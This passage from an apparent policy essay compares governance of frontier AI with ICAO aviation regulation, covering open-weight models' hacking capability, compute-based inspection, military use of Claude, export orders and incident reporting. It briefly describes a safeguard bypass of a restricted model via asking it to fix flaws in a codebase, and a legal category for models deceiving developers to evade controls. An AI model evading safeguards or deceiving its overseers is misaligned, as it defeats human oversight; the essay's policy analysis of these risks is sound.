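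The hacking results are more useful to a safety regulator than a general index. In one of AISI's tests, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, got as far as a closed model released less than seven months before it. The network had no active defenders, so either model might do worse against a defended one. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 and concluded that the gap was narrowing. Epoch AI's estimate in October was at the upper end of AISI's new range, so it is hard to say whether the narrowing has continued.

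A model well behind the frontier can still do damage. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them.

Defenders use the same models as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. For software at least, a few months' warning is useful because companies can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws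 before attackers have anything similar, but it would help much less against a new pathogen.

### Inspecting the developer instead

A model's development may be easier to inspect than its use. Trager and colleagues point out that training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one, and for that reason they want rules in place before and during training. A government that could never trace a million copies of a model might still be able to inspect the few data centres with enough scarce chips to train the best models.

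Nobody yet checks how much computing power developers use. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on figures that developers reported themselves and had no independent way to verify them. A developer could also split a training run across several sites, or train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which needs less computing power.

The computing power used to train a model is also an unreliable sign of its ability. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. Its estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, though Epoch AI labels that figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. If the estimates are roughly right, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 with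 less than a tenth of the computing. Kimi K2.5 would also fall below the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, so an inspector who looked only for very large training runs would have missed it.

Keeping track of developers would work better than counting operations. The strongest open-weight models come from a few companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Amazon. Their governments know who they are and could require a test before a model is released, much as a regulator certifies a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers. Aviation regulators keep checking each aircraft, airline and pilot for decades after certification, but nearly all regulation of an open-weight model would have to happen before release.

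The argument for inspecting developers therefore depends heavily on China, where most of these companies are based. Chinese regulators would have to hold back a model that failed inspection, even if the company wanted to give it away and the complaints came from foreign governments. American oversight also has a gap, because the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models does not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web.

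### Where Article 3 draws the line

ICAO avoided the hardest arguments about national security by excluding military flying. Article 3 limits the Chicago Convention to civil aircraft and treats aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" as state aircraft. State aircraft need special authorisation to fly over another country, but ICAO's standards do not apply to them.

ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994) explains that whether an aircraft is civil or state depends on how it is being used at the time. Its owner, markings and crew count only as evidence. The study lists eleven things to consider, such as what the aircraft is carrying, whether the public can buy a seat and whether the crew filed an ordinary flight plan. A civil airliner can therefore become a state aircraft when an army charters it to move troops.

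Governments first tried to define military aircraft by their technical features. After the First World War, the peace treaties barred Germany from having an air force, and the victors asked a committee of experts to distinguish military aircraft from civil ones. The experts said this was impossible, but the victors insisted, and in 1922 the committee produced nine rules based on features such as engine size, speed and load. It soon became clear that many civil aircraft also met the criteria for military ones, and governments later abandoned the rules. Defining military AI by computing power or test scores would probably fail in the same way, because the next commercial models would exceed the threshold.

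Defining state aircraft by their use leaves some doubtful cases. In October 1985 American aircraft intercepted an EgyptAir flight and made it land in Sicily, because people on board had suspected links to the hijacking of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. The pilot considered it a civil charter, but the United States called it a state aircraft, citing the flight's purpose, its secrecy and the armed military personnel on board. ICAO's staff thought no definition could remove every dispute, so they suggested that the Council adopt an official interpretation, including the list of things to consider, rather than proposing to rewrite Article 3. After almost fifty years, the only substantial difficulty they found was that some flights could be hard to classify.

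### One model for hospitals and armies

An aircraft makes one flight at a time, so officials can usually work out what that flight is for, whereas a general-purpose model can use the same parameters to summarise a patient's notes and rank military targets simultaneously.

Claude was doing both civilian and military work in early 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Maven targeting system began to incorporate Claude in late 2024. Commanders could use the combined system to list targets, rank them by importance and produce a new list after an attack. The American military hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, which began on 28 February. The Brennan Center, which describes Claude as trained for general tasks, says the military also reportedly used it in its January operation in Venezuela.

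Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it had previously applied only to foreign companies. American forces still used Claude for a strike on Tehran a few hours later, according to The Soufan Center (2026), and the Pentagon allowed six months to phase Claude out.

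The designation separated military from civilian use much as Article 3 does. Dario Amodei said that the Pentagon's notice covered Claude only where customers used it as a "direct part of" their military contracts (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. Lawyers could therefore divide a general-purpose model by use when a contract specified the use. Courts disagreed about whether the designation was lawful. In August, a judge in Northern California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). Four weeks later, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

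The export order in June barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, regardless of how they would use the models. It applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government was restricting the models for what they might be able to do if someone bypassed their safeguards, so the distinction between civil and military customers was irrelevant.

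An international testing body could lose access to a model during a security scare, when other governments would most want its opinion. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions that Britain's AISI helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. An order barring all foreign nationals from the model would also bar British testers.

An AI standards body that left out military use would also leave out military failures. ICAO's rules on accident investigation do not bind states when a state aircraft crashes. On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike on a school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Klare describes AI's role as unclear, and American officials blamed people and out-of-date maps. If a model did contribute to such an accident, its weakness might also be present in the version that civilians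 use, but a civilian AI body would have no right to see the findings.

### Why dual use did not stop ICAO

Aviation was never purely civilian either. The US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft is a modified Boeing 737. The American military built GPS and deliberately degraded the civilian signal until May 2000. Ten months later, ICAO's Council adopted satellite navigation standards covering GPS and Russia's equivalent, also a military system.

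That was possible because civilians and soldiers use different signals. ICAO could specify how accurate and reliable the civilian signal had to be without knowing anything about the encrypted military one. AI companies also have separate public and restricted versions. Anthropic, for example, sells Fable to the public and supplies Mythos to selected organisations. Fable has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos but more safeguards, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). An international AI body could set standards for the public version and leave governments to make their own rules for the restricted one.

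The separation between civilian and military versions is much less secure for AI than for GPS. Someone with an ordinary satellite receiver cannot turn the civilian signal into the military one, whereas someone who bypasses Fable's safeguards may get some of the abilities they were meant to block. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make its safeguards perfect. The safeguards would not limit a thief who copied the model's parameters. Rules about theft therefore have to cover the military's copies too, or the standard-setting body has to accept that those copies may be the weakest point.

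Article 3 contains a modest precedent for this. It requires states to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they write rules for their own aircraft. Governments could make a similar promise about the models they exempt, and agree to warn one another if such a model escaped or attacked civilian networks. The promise would be hard to verify, but it would be less demanding for governments than opening military systems to inspectors.

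### How aviation learned to report mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to spread such warnings. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA's analysts remove the names and publish what others can learn from the reports. The FAA will usually not penalize a pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, unless the case involves a crime or an accident.

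ICAO's rules on investigations follow similar reasoning. Annex 13 makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative. Investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. They must keep cockpit recordings and witness statements confidential unless an authority decides that disclosure would do more good than harm. Annex 19, which has applied since 2013, requires states to run compulsory and voluntary reporting systems and to protect the data.

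The protection does not cover gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, and prosecutors can run their own inquiries. After the 2002 collision over southern Germany, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company. ICAO's audits also show that many states are bad at investigating. But where the system works, an engineer who notices a fault has somewhere to report it, and competitors will hear about it.

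### What AI companies have to report

By 2026 some AI developers had a legal duty to report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires reports from developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the code of practice adds deadlines. A developer has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, generally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

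These deadlines are strict by aviation's standards, but both laws concentrate on harm that has already happened. The United crew's near miss over Virginia would not have counted as a serious incident under a similar definition. One category in California's law comes closer to covering near misses, because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the behaviour makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

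The FAA promises leniency to pilots who report their own mistakes, but neither law offers companies anything similar. California does keep the reports out of public records and protect certain employees from retaliation. Neither law creates an accident board separate from the regulator. Other jurisdictions may not require reporting at all, and most countries in the World Internet Conference's survey lacked stable arrangements for it.

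The events of June show how far AI practice is from an aviation investigation. When the FAA orders airlines to correct a dangerous fault, its directive describes the fault and the remedy. The letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, mostly by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It added that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. The government and the company settled the matter between themselves about two weeks later. An independent investigator could have told other developers whether they had the same weakness.

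One useful result was Anthropic's plan, reported by Bove, to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the government on a common scale for rating the severity of bypasses and a shared plan for responding to them. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable, so that it can study successful attacks. This is the closest thing AI has to a flight recorder, and it covers far more than the 25 hours a flight recorder holds. But customers give up some privacy, and developers get no such record when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

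### Disputes inside and around the companies

The public has often learned about safety disagreements inside AI companies from staff who resigned. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, left and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Former employees had signed agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI said that month that it would not enforce those agreements.

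By 2026 the disputes also involved governments. Politico, cited by Bove, reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. He might have been right about the risk, but both sides had reasons other than safety to take the positions they did. His company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the officials on the other side belonged to an administration that was fighting the company over military contracts.

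Public arguments do not prove that a safety culture is bad, and silence would be worse. Boeing's problems with the 737 MAX became widely known only after two crashes. An airline pilot with a worry can report it confidentially to people outside the company who can investigate, whereas an AI researcher may have an internal channel, a regulator with little experience, or a journalist.

### Could AI build the same habits?

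Aviation took decades to develop this culture. The Chicago Convention required accident inquiries in 1944, but ICAO did not adopt its first standards for them until 1951, and confidential reporting in the United States began in 1976. It would be unreasonable to expect a young industry like AI to have all of it already.

Airlines also had a selfish reason to cooperate, because a crash makes people nervous about flying with any of them. Trager and colleagues expect AI to be similar, arguing that one major failure anywhere could frighten investors and turn the public against the technology, as Chernobyl and Fukushima did with nuclear power. Anthropic made a version of this argument in June, warning that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

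Shared reputation is a weaker incentive in AI than in aviation, though. It gives each company a reason to want the others to be careful, but also a reason to hide its own failures. An airline cannot hide a crash, but an AI company may be able to hide a model's dangerous behaviour in testing. Describing that behaviour in full could also show competitors how the model works, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting much of METR's evidence about the company's research.

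Anonymity is also harder to provide. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a detailed report would often identify the company even if it didn't name it. An AI scheme could still protect the individual who reported, and could share technical details with other developers' safety teams before publishing anything. Other reporting would have to be compulsory, with a lighter penalty for companies that report early.

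### Which differences matter most

**Open-weight release** is the only one of these differences that could defeat an ICAO-style body outright. An international body could not regulate the use of published models as states regulate flights. It could regulate their development, but only if every country with a capable developer took part. If one country stayed out and its companies kept publishing models, everyone would have them. Closing markets to such a developer would achieve little, because it gives its models away. The body could still delay the spread of dangerous abilities by three to seven months at the current lag. That delay would help against software attacks, which people can prepare for, but would not be enough against biological weapons.

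The danger is greatest if China stays out, because most of the leading open-weight developers are there. If China and the United States both tested models before publication, the danger would be much smaller, at least until developers elsewhere caught up. Stolen models would remain a risk either way.

The second difference is dual use. Normally it would only limit the body to civilian models, as Article 3 limited ICAO to civil aircraft, and these would still include the products most people use. It would do much more damage if governments treated every frontier model as a security asset and kept foreign testers away. Each country would then have to trust the others' certificates without being able to check them, which rivals are unlikely to do. The American order lasted about two weeks, so it is more a warning of how this could happen than evidence that it has. States could reduce the risk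 by agreeing in advance that a security order will not cut off a named group of international testers.

AI's weak safety culture would do the least lasting damage. At first, an international standards body would know too little about failures and near misses, and its standards would be worse as a result. But a poor safety culture can improve, and the body could help by defining incidents, protecting people who report them and insisting that developers share what they learn. It could not apply these measures to a model that is already on thousands of private computers.
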